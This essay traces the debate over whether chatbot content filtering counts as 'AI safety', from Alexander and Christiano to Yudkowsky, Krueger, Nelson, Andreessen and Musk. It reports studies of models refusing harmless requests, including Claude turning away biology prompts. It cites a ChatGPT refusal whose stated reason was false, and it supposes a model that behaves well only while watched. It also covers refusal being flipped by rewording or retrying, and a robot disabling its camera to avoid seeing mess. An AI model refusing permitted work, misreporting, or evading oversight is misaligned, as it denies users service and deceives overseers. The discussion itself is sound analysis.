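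Alexander asked readers to put aside whether keeping a chatbot from being racist was "vitally important or incredibly cringe". He argued that OpenAI wanted to do it and had some of the cleverest people in the world working on it, but had failed. He had recently written about a smaller example, in which Redwood Research, a safety group, tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. Redwood had to find and penalise 6,000 bad outputs just to halve the failure rate, and clever users could still get around the training.

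He thought this refuted two old reassurances. The first was that an AI only does what its programmers tell it to do, but nobody at OpenAI had told ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car. The second was that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would know what its makers had meant, but ChatGPT could explain very well why a certain answer would be wrong and then give that answer.

Part of the essay does resemble the complaint about content policing. Alexander supposed that OpenAI's raters rewarded answers for being helpful, true and inoffensive, and he gave an example of those aims conflicting. When asked about the average heights of men and women, ChatGPT would not state that men are taller, which Alexander called an "inoffensive lie". He expected careless training to push the model in a circle, because penalties for unhelpful answers would produce false ones and penalties for false answers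 would produce offensive ones. The answer about height is more serious than a refused joke because it misinforms the user. It was also surely an accident, since hardly anyone in AI ethics wants a chatbot to deny facts about height.

His greatest worry was that a smarter system could evade the training entirely by behaving well while people watched and misbehaving later. He concluded that people who want less racist AI now and people who don't want "murderbots" to kill them in twenty years "need to get on the same side right away", because neither could get what they wanted from companies that did not control their products.

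This is a good argument for cooperation on technical research, but it settles less than Alexander hoped. Even when a company can make a model do exactly what it wants, people still have to decide what the company should want, which is what the ethics researchers had been asking all along. Not all his readers agreed with him, either. One commenter was pleased to think that "the woke" could never make full use of a superintelligence, because they would have to lobotomise it first.

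Paul Christiano, who helped develop rating-based training, drew a different lesson that month. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, he put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction at around 10 to 20%. He agreed that chatbots were useful for testing alignment methods, but feared that if companies used those methods to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", frustrated users would turn against alignment itself. He described alignment as a technical ability, like steering, that lets developers choose whether a model writes sexual content or comments on politics. As an alignment researcher, he did not want to push those choices in either direction, but he wanted to stop developers from deploying anything with a significant chance of killing everyone.

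A commenter replied that the backlash had already begun. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had retrained version 2.0 on data without sexual images. The new version seemed worse at drawing people, presumably because the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of them. Users were angry, and at least one bought a machine with four high-end processors to train their own model. This counts against the advice in the "safety theater" post, whose author had expected people to resent this method less.

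Other readers challenged the comparison to steering. One argued that if only a few companies can afford to build powerful models, those companies might all give their models the same ideology and gain more cultural power than universities or newspapers ever had. Christiano answered that anyone who fears this should oppose developing AI itself rather than hope that nobody can control it. Another commenter complained that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". The reply was that honesty and helpfulness had each been bigger parts of the work on ChatGPT than political correctness. Although Christiano was the researcher who most clearly stated the fear that this grievance would cause a backlash, he thought people were overstating the "censorship".

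In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper agreed about the backlash but rejected the idea that existential safety work could be separated from today's applications.

### What blocking slurs can teach about control

Alexander's case for an alliance assumes that researchers can learn something about controlling much stronger systems from the filters on today's chatbots. Aaronson gave a good reason to think they can. He had known Yudkowsky's arguments since about 2006 but kept his distance, because he thought a science needs either experiments or rigorous mathematics and alignment had neither. He feared that without either, people would work on whatever their leaders called important. GPT-3 and DALL-E changed his mind, because researchers could now test a safety measure on a real system.

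Slurs suit this kind of experiment because researchers can run thousands of trials cheaply and anyone can tell when the model has failed. One LessWrong commenter reported hearing the same argument from a manager on OpenAI's safety team. Another commenter accepted the argument but said that a company could do the research without forcing the filter on its customers.

The ease of checking for slurs is also their main weakness as a test. A rater can spot a slur in a second, but nobody can reliably spot the flaw in a plan written by a system much cleverer than they are. In a 2023 statement quoted in MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, OpenAI accepted that training on human feedback relies on people's ability to supervise the AI, and so "will not scale to superintelligence". If a company can't prevent a fault that anyone can see, it probably can't prevent one that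 nobody can see. But success with slurs is very little evidence about the harder case, and no evidence about a model that behaves well only while people are watching.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, summarises earlier experiments which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal, that changes of wording can flip it, and that the model stores it separately from its estimate of whether the request is harmful. A model could therefore refuse a request that it internally rates as harmless, or grant one that it rates as harmful. A model that has learned to decline in words may also fail to hold back when it can act, for instance by running commands or using other software. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, called "refusal transfer failure". Work on offensive text helped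 to uncover these findings, which are useful for understanding how to control models but also give reason not to assume that a polite chatbot is safe.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

In 2022, people arguing about needless refusals relied mostly on screenshots. Researchers have since measured these refusals, usually with sets of prompts that sound dangerous but are not.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download. They used four sets of prompts, collected 7.1 million responses, and had two other language models judge each one. They measured how often a model refused a harmless prompt and how often it produced unsafe text in reply to a harmful one. On one set of prompts, five of the models scored as follows:

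| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Complied with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless requests and still wrote unsafe text for more than a tenth of the harmful ones. This supports the suspicion in the "safety theater" post that frequent refusals are no evidence of safety. But Qwen did well on both measures, which counts against Alexander's picture of a company going in circles. The judges agreed closely on needless refusals but much less on what counted as unsafe text, so the middle column is more reliable. Most of the models are also small, and some are several years old.

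Many of the needless refusals happened merely because a prompt mentioned a sensitive subject. Llama-3-8B would not help plan a website for debate about free speech. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, it declined to say anything that might be discriminatory. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. Meanwhile, the models tested were worse at blocking attacks on disabled people. Bias researchers had reported the underlying fault before ChatGPT existed. Al Hasan and Biswas cite papers from 2020 and 2021 showing that programs that rate text for toxicity had learned to treat the names of minority groups as signs of abuse. People in AI ethics were therefore among the first to document the kind of clumsy filter that critics later blamed on them.

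The refusals did not all favour one political side either. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reprints older cases in which Llama 2 would not write a tweet in favour of legal abortion and Claude 3 Haiku would not write an email promoting atheism. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on 29 sensitive survey questions. Those on LGBTQ+ subjects had the highest refusal rate, 42%, although the models were reasonably accurate when they answered. Two anecdotes and a short questionnaire can't establish which side is affected more, but they fit the claim in the "safety theater" post that the left had reason to be annoyed too.

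Whether needless refusals are becoming less common depends on the test. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to answer as people of various backgrounds, and found that needless refusals dropped to almost nothing in the Llama 3 series. They rose in Google's Gemma 2, whose medium-sized version refused 13.18% of the time on a task about offensiveness. But Al Hasan and Biswas used different prompts and found that Llama's needless refusals rose slightly, from 6.62% in Llama 2 to 8.61% in Llama 3.1.

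In August 2026 Jordan gave six commercial models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, and counted a refusal only when two judges agreed. The models hardly ever refused the harmless requests in the older, classic collections. This result probably overstates how well they do, because companies have had years to fix the kinds of mistake those collections test for. Jordan also gave the models four more chances at each prompt they had refused, except the harmful ones. Each model refused between 9 and 144 prompts on some tries and answered them on others, so a user can sometimes get past a needless refusal by asking again.

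Some of the worst recent figures come from prompts about biology, not slurs. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models 12 harmless prompts about biological research, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of the 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25. Across all 180 of the benchmark's trials, which also included prompts from outside the harmless group, DeepSeek R1 refused none and Mistral Large 3 refused one. Amazon's Nova Pro also refused one, but it refused 86.7% when the researchers framed the same prompts differently. Twelve prompts are too few for a precise rate, but the gap between Claude and its rivals is far too wide to be chance. A model that refuses nothing may simply not be screening for harmful requests.

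When Claude turns away a biologist in 2026, the cause is probably a filter against biological weapons. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared leading models on requests that put their rules in conflict, and attributed Claude 4 Opus's high refusal rate on biology to Anthropic's classifiers. The complaint in 2022 was that companies were annoying their users to protect a brand and calling it safety. The people who complained wanted "safety" to mean preventing mass death, which is the purpose of this filter.

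## "AI notkilleveryoneism" and who widened the word "safety"

The "safety theater" post argued that companies should use separate names for separate kinds of safety work. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism" for the effort to keep AI from wiping out humanity, a name too blunt for any company to plausibly apply to software that filters out rude jokes. The name never really caught on. People also disagreed about who had widened the meaning of "safety", and some blamed the researchers who worried about extinction.

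### The coinage

Yudkowsky probably coined the name in late 2022 or early 2023. The year 2023 comes from legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism*, a copy of an entry in the volunteer-written dictionary Wiktionary. This is a weak source, but two dated posts are consistent with it. On 7 October 2022 his colleague Nate Soares published *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to reason about any subject as people do. Soares wrote that he usually said he cared about "alignment", not "safety", but that "alignment" was losing its meaning too and he might need a new word soon. By 21 March 2023 the term was familiar enough for a post on the website of MIRI (2023), Soares and Yudkowsky's institute, to mention an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem" in its first sentence. Yudkowsky could still have used the word earlier on social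 media.

He had been just as blunt before he had the name. He opened *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons for pessimism, by admitting that he had several times failed to write a well-organised list of reasons "why AGI will kill you". In a Time article in spring 2023, he wrote that by safety he meant only "not killing literally everyone", not perfect safety, and that even this could easily take thirty years to achieve.

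A LessWrong commenter quoted Yudkowsky's reason for giving up the name "AI safety", which he said now meant "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". The commenter assumed Yudkowsky meant Timnit Gebru and people like her. Another person replied that Yudkowsky was wrong, since people usually called that work AI ethics.

His description combines a complaint about researchers' politics with a complaint that they choose problems that will get them papers and grants. The second would be a fair worry whatever their politics. The "safety theater" post had already made a version of the complaint about the word "safety" without bringing in politics, and that version was easier to defend.

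Yudkowsky gave a calmer reason in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor (Albergotti, 2024). He said that stopping AI from killing everyone and making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly were different problems, and that it was usually wiser to think about different problems differently. This is a good argument for having two names, but it doesn't settle which group should keep "AI safety".

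### Why the name stayed marginal

Zvi Mowshowitz used the term "AI notkilleveryoneism" in his newsletter, and a LessWrong commenter wanted to rename the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, after some easier-to-say version of "AIdontkilleveryoneism". The blog post *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (May 2023) welcomed the fact that people could suddenly talk about the danger in public, after an open letter had called for a pause in AI development and Yudkowsky had replied that a pause was not enough. The post also said that the stakes were higher than "merely killing all humans", though this still felt odd to say, so even for a supporter the name left out part of what was at stake.

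"Notkilleveryoneism" sounded absurd. One LessWrong commenter, who wanted a firm distinction between existential risk and "standard corporate censorship", thought the word "simply too ridiculous sounding to spread". In the comments on *Anti-'FOOM' (stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing)*, an EA Forum post about rationalist slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly, a reader gave "woke" as an example of a slightly silly label that had spread. "Woke" is a much shorter word, and its opponents had used it to bring together politicians, academics and voters in several countries.

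A more serious objection came from people who shared the fear. One LessWrong commenter thought that AI systems that seized control would probably not kill literally everyone, because they might care about people a little or have something to gain from keeping them alive. He still saw a substantial chance that at least a billion people would die. He compared using the word "notkilleveryoneism" to campaigning against Vladimir Putin and describing the job as stopping him from killing everybody in the United States. Putin might conceivably do that, but it isn't the main thing the campaigner expects or the main reason to oppose him.

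The post's author agreed that the concern was reasonable. He said he did not use the word himself, and he checked his own writing for careless uses of "extinction". The objection damages the name more than the jokes about it do. The only advantage of "notkilleveryoneism" is that its literal meaning makes it hard to redefine, and anyone who uses it loosely, to include a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, gives up that advantage.

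Critics used "doomer" because the movement had no agreed name. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay by an outsider, says that the movement first called itself "AI safety", dropped that name when people with smaller concerns adopted it, and then lost "alignment" in the same way. The essay's author regretted being rude but could find no other short name that readers would understand. A LessWrong commenter was told that "AI safety" now referred to somebody else and that "doomer" was an insult, and he decided to be rude rather than inaccurate. He thought the movement should find a better name itself, which seems fair.

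The dictionary entry doesn't help much either. It defines "AI notkilleveryoneism" as "AI safety", adding in brackets that this means preventing harms such as literal human extinction.

### Existential safety, alignment and security

A more sober term, "existential safety", had existed since at least June 2020, when *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) distinguished it from safety in general. Critch and Krueger thought the AI systems of the time were too limited to threaten humanity's existence. They thought work on making self-driving cars safe might still help with stronger systems later, but that a method that worked only on weak systems could give people false confidence.

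They put fairness, accountability and transparency in a separate category. They wrote that many such problems did not directly threaten anyone's body or property and so were "not often considered AI safety problems". But if AI came to have much more influence over the world, ethical failures in how people governed it could threaten human survival, much as a badly governed state can endanger its citizens. This distinction gave extinction its own name without treating ethics as trivial, which probably makes it the best of the substitutes.

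A LessWrong commenter pointed out that people easily shorten "AI existential safety" to "AI safety", which to many people meant self-driving cars, and that "community safety" was already a term for dealing with harassment. Another commenter expected any successful name to lose its intended meaning too, and thought even "catastrophic risk" could come to cover accidents that kill dozens of people instead of millions.

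"Alignment" did catch on, but it too acquired several meanings. David Krueger, the second author of the 2020 report, wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that the term had become more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to existential risk. The LessWrong question *[Resolved] Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?* cast doubt on its popularity, because its author had seen only people from the rationalist community call it the preferred term. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger describes a researcher who recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

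People also disagreed about what alignment was supposed to achieve. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* divides alignment into "aimability", getting an AI to do what its owner intends, and "goalcraft", choosing goals that would lead to a good outcome. A system that faithfully carries out a dictator's orders meets the first standard but badly fails the second. Christiano had used roughly the first meaning when he compared alignment to steering. A filter that blocks exactly what a company wants blocked would count as well-aimed, even if its users find it annoying.

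It is also unclear whether "AI alignment" ever referred only to existential risk. A commenter on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* first defended the view that it did, noting that gender bias was not among the harms Nick Bostrom had in mind when he wrote about controlling a superintelligence. But on reflection, the commenter did not believe the term had ever been so narrow.

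The most recent substitute is "AI security", which the British government adopted when it renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025. Krueger sees it partly as a rebranding in response to political attacks on "safety". One LessWrong commenter had a better reason for liking the term, preferring to hire computer security specialists over machine learning academics because security people already had good habits for thinking about severe threats.

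But "security" fits only some of the danger. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm, with a system working as it should when nobody is attacking it. By that definition, stopping a terrorist from using a chatbot to make a weapon belongs to security, while stopping an AI that pursues a bad goal by itself belongs to safety. Yudkowsky mostly fears that kind of AI, and "security" can cover it only if the AI itself counts as the attacker.

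### Krueger and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Krueger considers himself a long-standing member of the existential safety community, and he thinks that community widened the word "safety". In his account, people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their work on existential risk look more legitimate, by including things like "making self-driving cars not crash". He says "existential safety" became popular later to fight the resulting dilution. Krueger later helped direct research at the UK's institute alongside Yarin Gal, who described his own field as AI safety but did not use the term "existential safety".

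His main example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Its six authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and included Paul Christiano. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from a poorly designed machine learning system. It illustrates them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

If the designers reward the robot only for cleaning, it might knock over a vase because going around the vase takes longer. It might also switch off its camera so that it sees no mess. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to advise it about every object on the floor. While learning to mop, it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. If it trained in a factory, it might use harsh chemicals that ruin the office, or try to wash somebody's pet with soap.

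These examples hardly involve extinction. Amodei and colleagues said that public discussion had concentrated on extreme cases, such as a superintelligence with a badly written goal. They thought researchers could study accidents productively without such cases, which tended to make the discussion "unnecessarily speculative". But they expected the same basic faults to matter more as AI became more capable.

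This supports Krueger's claim that the safety community attached the word "safety" to ordinary engineering problems. His account of the motive is harder to check. The paper's stated reason was that these problems were ready for experiments, while Krueger presents the search for legitimacy as his own view of what people were doing. Both could be true, because scientists take a field more seriously once it has experiments. Scott Aaronson, for example, avoided alignment for years because it lacked them.

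The paper did not, however, extend "safety" to bias or discrimination. It expressed strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but treated those subjects as separate from accidents. Offensive language appears only as an example in the discussion of unfamiliar inputs. A model might give a wrong medical diagnosis so confidently that no doctor checks it, or produce offensive text while confidently rating it as harmless. In both cases, the paper's concern was the model's misplaced confidence.

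The wider meaning also took a while to spread. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still treated AI safety as a technical field concerned with extinction, separate from the technical fields of fairness, which dealt with inequity, and resilient robot design, which dealt with accidents. Even accidents therefore fell outside AI safety. Two months later, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) said that AI safety "focuses on long-term risks" from AGI, and called the 2016 paper a landmark in that field. At least some readers had taken the 2016 paper as a contribution to the old subject and hadn't noticed a new one.

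Something else must explain how "safety" came to include offensive speech. One likely cause, which Krueger mentions, is that racial and gender bias were major targets of the first efforts to align large language models. Those efforts gave alignment researchers something to measure and companies a less embarrassing product to sell. By 2022 OpenAI was describing its ban on photorealistic faces in DALL-E as a safety measure.

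### Nelson's claim that safety was always broad

Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, rejected the idea that anyone had widened the word. She told Albergotti that academic researchers had first defined the problem of safe algorithms, and that trust and safety teams had built on their work. She said this foundational work "always included a broad definition of safety". By her account, the British government changed the meaning in the autumn of 2023, when it announced an institute that would concentrate on technical problems with future advanced AI.

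She has a point about the word "safety" by itself. eBay was using it for fraud prevention in 1999, and engineers had used it for much longer. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) draws on books and papers about the safety of aircraft, medicines and the internet. People working on those subjects used the word independently of any concern about superintelligence.

The record for the phrase "AI safety" supports her much less. Besides the two papers from 2021, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for teams running AI projects, used "safety" to mean accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. It treated a project's effects on people's wellbeing and on the public as related but separate. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that people did not often count fairness as a safety problem. These documents differ on whether AI safety meant preventing extinction or making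 software reliable, but none of them supports the word "always".

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that actually guides how they use a word. This distinction offers one explanation for why both sides felt sure. Many safety researchers would define safety broadly, as something like reducing harm from AI, but in practice they tended to treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal or as somebody else's field. Nelson could therefore quote broad definitions, and Yudkowsky could point out that hardly anyone had followed them.

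Harding and Kirk-Giannini still think it is better to adopt the broad meaning. How people draw a field's boundaries affects who gets money and whom politicians consult, and they argue that projects should compete on how much harm they would prevent. This is a serious reason for widening the word, unrelated to hiding the risk of extinction. But a shared name doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a politician who wants to be seen supporting "AI safety" can fund whichever part is cheapest.

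Governments used "AI safety" in different ways in 2023. According to Albergotti, the new American AI Safety Institute had a mandate that ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Nelson cited a speech that Vice President Kamala Harris gave around the time of the British announcement. The speech covered young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers, issues that Nelson thought had some support in both parties. She was right that the broad meaning was American policy by then, but a speech from 2023 is weak evidence of what the term had meant before ChatGPT.

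Some people on the ethics side thought the word "safety" suited them badly. *AI Safety* (2024), whose full title calls AI safety "insufficient and possibly problematic", compared the British and American AI safety institutes and raised the concern that safety work would favour visible harms. For example, a model might disadvantage a woman without her ever noticing, and nobody would report it. Researchers with that concern could easily prefer a word such as "transparency" or "accountability".

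### Yudkowsky's faction

Yudkowsky offered Semafor a much more hostile explanation. He said most people in the field of AI bias had been "very scornful" of extinction risk. He guessed that this faction wanted to end work on preventing extinction by broadening any word that described it.

The first part is roughly right about the prominent critics. Olle Häggström found that demands for the other side to give up attention came mostly from ethics researchers. Nelson also argued for the broad meaning in *Science* in July 2023, writing that making advanced AI safe included dealing with risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. But she did so openly and gave a reason, and someone can want "safety" to cover bias without wanting it to leave out extinction.

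Other evidence fits poorly with the guess that ethics researchers were trying to capture the name "AI safety". In 2023, the policy director of Data & Society published an essay warning readers about AI safety's "siren song". Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which *AI Safety vs. AI Security* gives as an example of the all-encompassing meaning. Companies also had their own reasons for widening the word. Google's managers moved 90% of one AI ethics group into the company's trust and safety team, a decision that can be explained without a plot by the researchers.

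Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, gave Albergotti a theory similar to Yudkowsky's. He called the confusion of terms "purposeful" and said it benefited people obsessed with diversity programmes, who were good at navigating bureaucracies. The article gives no example of anyone confusing the terms on purpose. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* has a slightly more plausible version, in which other groups wanted to borrow the intellectual authority of the people worried about extinction. That would at least explain why someone who disliked those people might want their name, but the essay's opening account of the names doesn't identify anyone who did this.

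Someone can reject the theory and still think the broad name was a mistake. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, wanted people to be more precise: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." A person who attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee on AI that week feared that "AI safety" would become a synonym for "woke AI" and that work on bioweapons would suffer as a result.

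Albergotti agreed, and asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. The comparison is a good argument against giving one agency every job, but a weaker one about how to use the word "safety", because people talk about road safety, food safety and workplace safety without expecting one office to handle them all.

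### The LessWrong thread on equivocation

In a LessWrong thread on the same confusion, one commenter blamed people working on existential risk, and was much harsher about them than Krueger. He thought they were deliberately blurring the two meanings to gain political capital with the left, which was generally hostile to technology companies. He gave four examples. A Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk had argued that near-term and long-term harms were the same. An introductory course on AI safety had listed about a dozen "leftist" issues before AI takeover. President Biden's executive order on AI was largely about discrimination and bias. And safety staff at OpenAI had mixed up brand safety with existential safety because it gave them more influence inside the company.

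He said it would be too much work to find links for all of these. The OpenAI example would be the most damaging if true, but he offered nothing to support it. The executive order is a poor example because White House officials had their own reasons to write about discrimination. The Cambridge researchers may simply have believed what they said. Critch and Krueger had also seen connections between present-day ethics and long-term survival, but they carefully kept the names separate.

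Another commenter offered what he called a less sinister explanation, based on his own experience in AI research. Researchers decide that alignment is important and look for an experiment. They can't test a superintelligence because none exists, so they test something similar in a small model, then mention the long-term danger when they explain why the result matters. The commenter compared this to psychologists who set out to understand the nature of the mind and end up testing twenty undergraduates because that is what they can afford.

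Academics know how to read such claims, he said, but in AI the researchers also make many of the decisions at important companies. So a company can have a "long-term safety" team that mostly works on small, short-term problems, and nobody finds this strange. This explanation fits the 2016 paper well. Amodei and colleagues chose a cleaning robot because they could reason about it in detail, and said they expected the same problems to become more important later. It also fits the early work on slurs, which were easy to test.

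The thread then turned to whether the same people worked on both AI safety and corporate censorship. One participant said that Claude would refuse to write a sexy story or explain how to make a plague, giving the same justification for both. He concluded that similar methods, and probably similar teams, produced both refusals. He told safety researchers that if they wanted people who hated corporate censorship to stop hating AI safety, they should either stop helping with the censorship or show that its benefits outweighed its harms.

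Another participant answered that trust and safety staff did most of the detailed work on content rules, although safety teams worried about existential risk had developed the method of training on human ratings. The first man accepted that the other probably knew better, but still guessed that companies had mostly used the alignment teams' practical results for censorship, even if a different team did the censoring.

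## Andreessen and Musk turn the complaint on AI safety

In late 2022 and 2023, the complaint about content rules reached people with far more money and much larger audiences than the rationalist bloggers. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, suggested that "woke" training taught AI to lie. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described alignment itself as the next stage of online censorship. Musk shared the safety researchers' fear of powerful AI, but Andreessen thought it was absurd, and his attack also targeted the people who had been making the complaint.

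### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen published this essay in June 2023 on the website of a16z, the investment firm he co-founded. It came out about a week after hundreds of experts signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in Fortune.

Andreessen divided the people calling for AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The names come from Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling alcohol illegally. He wrote that anyone with a salary or grant for spreading panic about AI was probably a bootlegger, and he put the "AI safety expert" and the "AI ethicist" in the same profession. Someone's financial interest is a poor basis for judging their argument, and it would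 count just as heavily against an investor in technology companies who argues that nobody should regulate them.

Andreessen dismissed the risk of extinction from AI as a "category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip machine isn't alive either, and it does damage by pursuing a goal people gave it. Andreessen also called the movement an apocalypse cult and complained that its members could not say what evidence would prove them wrong. The complaint about evidence is more serious, and Scott Aaronson had once shared it.

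Andreessen made his argument about censorship in response to a separate fear, that AI will ruin society by producing hate speech and misinformation. He conceded that every platform needs some rules, since almost every society forbids child pornography and incitement to violence. But he said the fights over social media had taught him that the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". Once a company builds a system for removing something plainly bad, such as one hateful word or the false claim that the Pope is dead, he argued, government agencies and activists demand that it remove more, and they never stop.

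Andreessen thought the same kind of people who had made demands of social media companies were now making the same demands of AI under the name of "alignment". He expected this fight to matter much more than the one over social media, because AI would probably become the "control layer for everything in the world". He also asked whose values AI was supposed to align with. Ethics researchers had been asking that for years, mostly because they wanted more people to have a say, while Andreessen's main aim was to get rid of the "thought police".

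Andreessen reversed the meanings of "AI safety" and "AI alignment." He wrote that people who feared AI would kill everyone used the first term, and that people worried about social harms used the second, newer one. But Nate Soares had preferred "alignment" because he was worried about extinction, and Paul Christiano had compared alignment to steering. The mistake makes alignment look much more like social media moderation than it is, because research on how to steer a model resembles content moderation only if someone has already decided to steer it away from certain opinions. The mistake was partly understandable, since companies had used this steering mostly to make chatbots inoffensive.

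Andreessen reported that the original safety people were frustrated that the term's meaning had changed and now wanted to call their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name he found "at least clear". He agreed with Yudkowsky that people worried about hate speech had partly taken over the movement, but he also rejected the movement in its original form.

Fortune (2023) pointed out that the essay gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. Andreessen could easily have found one, such as ChatGPT dodging Alexander's question about men's and women's heights.

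### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

In June, Andreessen had separated the fear of murderous robots from the fear of hate speech, but *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published in October, put them on one list. In it, he endorses accelerationism, the deliberate speeding up of technology, and argues that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

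Near the end of "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen wrote that society had suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology for six decades. He said the campaign's names included "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", along with "sustainability", "social responsibility" and "risk management". A few lines later he added "speech control and thought control" to the enemies. He said these enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. His list still put the concerns of AI safety advocates who had objected in 2022 to companies calling profanity filters "safety" alongside the work of the teams that ran those filters.

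Andreessen barely argued for the grouping in his manifesto. He wrote that many of the ideas behind the campaign derived from Communism, which is a strange origin for concern about existential risk in particular. The institute Yudkowsky founded originally set out to build a superintelligence, and many of its admirers were libertarians.

Fortune (2023) read the manifesto as a sequel to the June essay and thought both were largely attacks on ideological opponents. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) objected to the list because testimony in the fraud trial of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried was then showing what can happen when a company ignores risk management. The example is awkward, because Andreessen's firm had not invested in FTX, and in June he had named Bankman-Fried as one of the wealthy donors to the AI risk "cult".

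### Musk on "woke" AI

Musk began complaining about ChatGPT shortly after its release. In December 2022 he tweeted that the danger of training AI "to be woke—in other words, lie—is deadly". By March 2023 he was recruiting researchers for a rival company and had posted a meme in which "BasedAI" drove away both "Woke AI" and "Closed AI", according to *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI* (Perrigo, 2023). People on the online right use "based" to praise someone for voicing controversial opinions. Musk formed a new company in Nevada on 9 March, Fortune (2023) reported, and in April he announced a ChatGPT competitor called TruthGPT.

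Musk's reasons were nearly the opposite of Andreessen's. That same March he told Tesla investors that AI was "quite a dangerous technology" and he feared he had helped to speed it up. If AI is dangerous, a habit of lying makes it more dangerous, because people can't correct a system that misleads them. Alexander had published a more careful version of this worry in the same month as Musk's tweet.

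The phrase "in other words" is the weak part of Musk's claim, because a chatbot that declines to tell a racist joke has not lied to anyone. Musk's critics also had a good point that a model without this training repeats the prejudices of the internet and still makes things up. Perrigo thought Musk was confusing the general unreliability of language models with companies' largely separate efforts to make them less racist and sexist.

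One of the best-known complaints of early 2023 does involve something like a lie. Fortune (2023) recounted how users found that ChatGPT refused to write a poem praising Donald Trump, on the ground that it could only give "neutral and informative answers", but would write one praising Joe Biden. Refusing both poems would have been honest, but because ChatGPT was willing to praise Biden, the reason it gave for refusing to praise Trump was false.

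Rumman Chowdhury, who had led AI ethics at Twitter until Musk bought the company and dismissed her, told Perrigo that Musk was undermining work that made the products better and more useful. Michael Cohen, a safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected instead to "Closed AI", which he took as an attack on keeping powerful models out of public hands. He said it was "ludicrous" to fix the dangers of uncontrolled AI by giving more people AI that they could not control. Igor Babuschkin, a researcher whom Musk had approached, said the aim was better reasoning and accuracy, not a chatbot with fewer safety features.

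Perrigo's article also helps show where Andreessen's argument came from. In March 2023, three months before the essay, right-wing influencers were already comparing the rules for chatbots to social media companies' rules on hate speech. Andreessen credited his "front row seat" at the social media fights. Safety writers had given him the story about stolen words, and possibly some confidence that insiders agreed with him, but others were already making the charge of censorship independently of them.

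### What Mowshowitz accepted

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote and then deleted detailed rebuttals of Andreessen and of the economist Tyler Cowen, who had criticised the extinction statement. In Mowshowitz (2023), *AI #15*, he called their arguments "remarkably terrible" but said that answering them point by point would miss what was going on.

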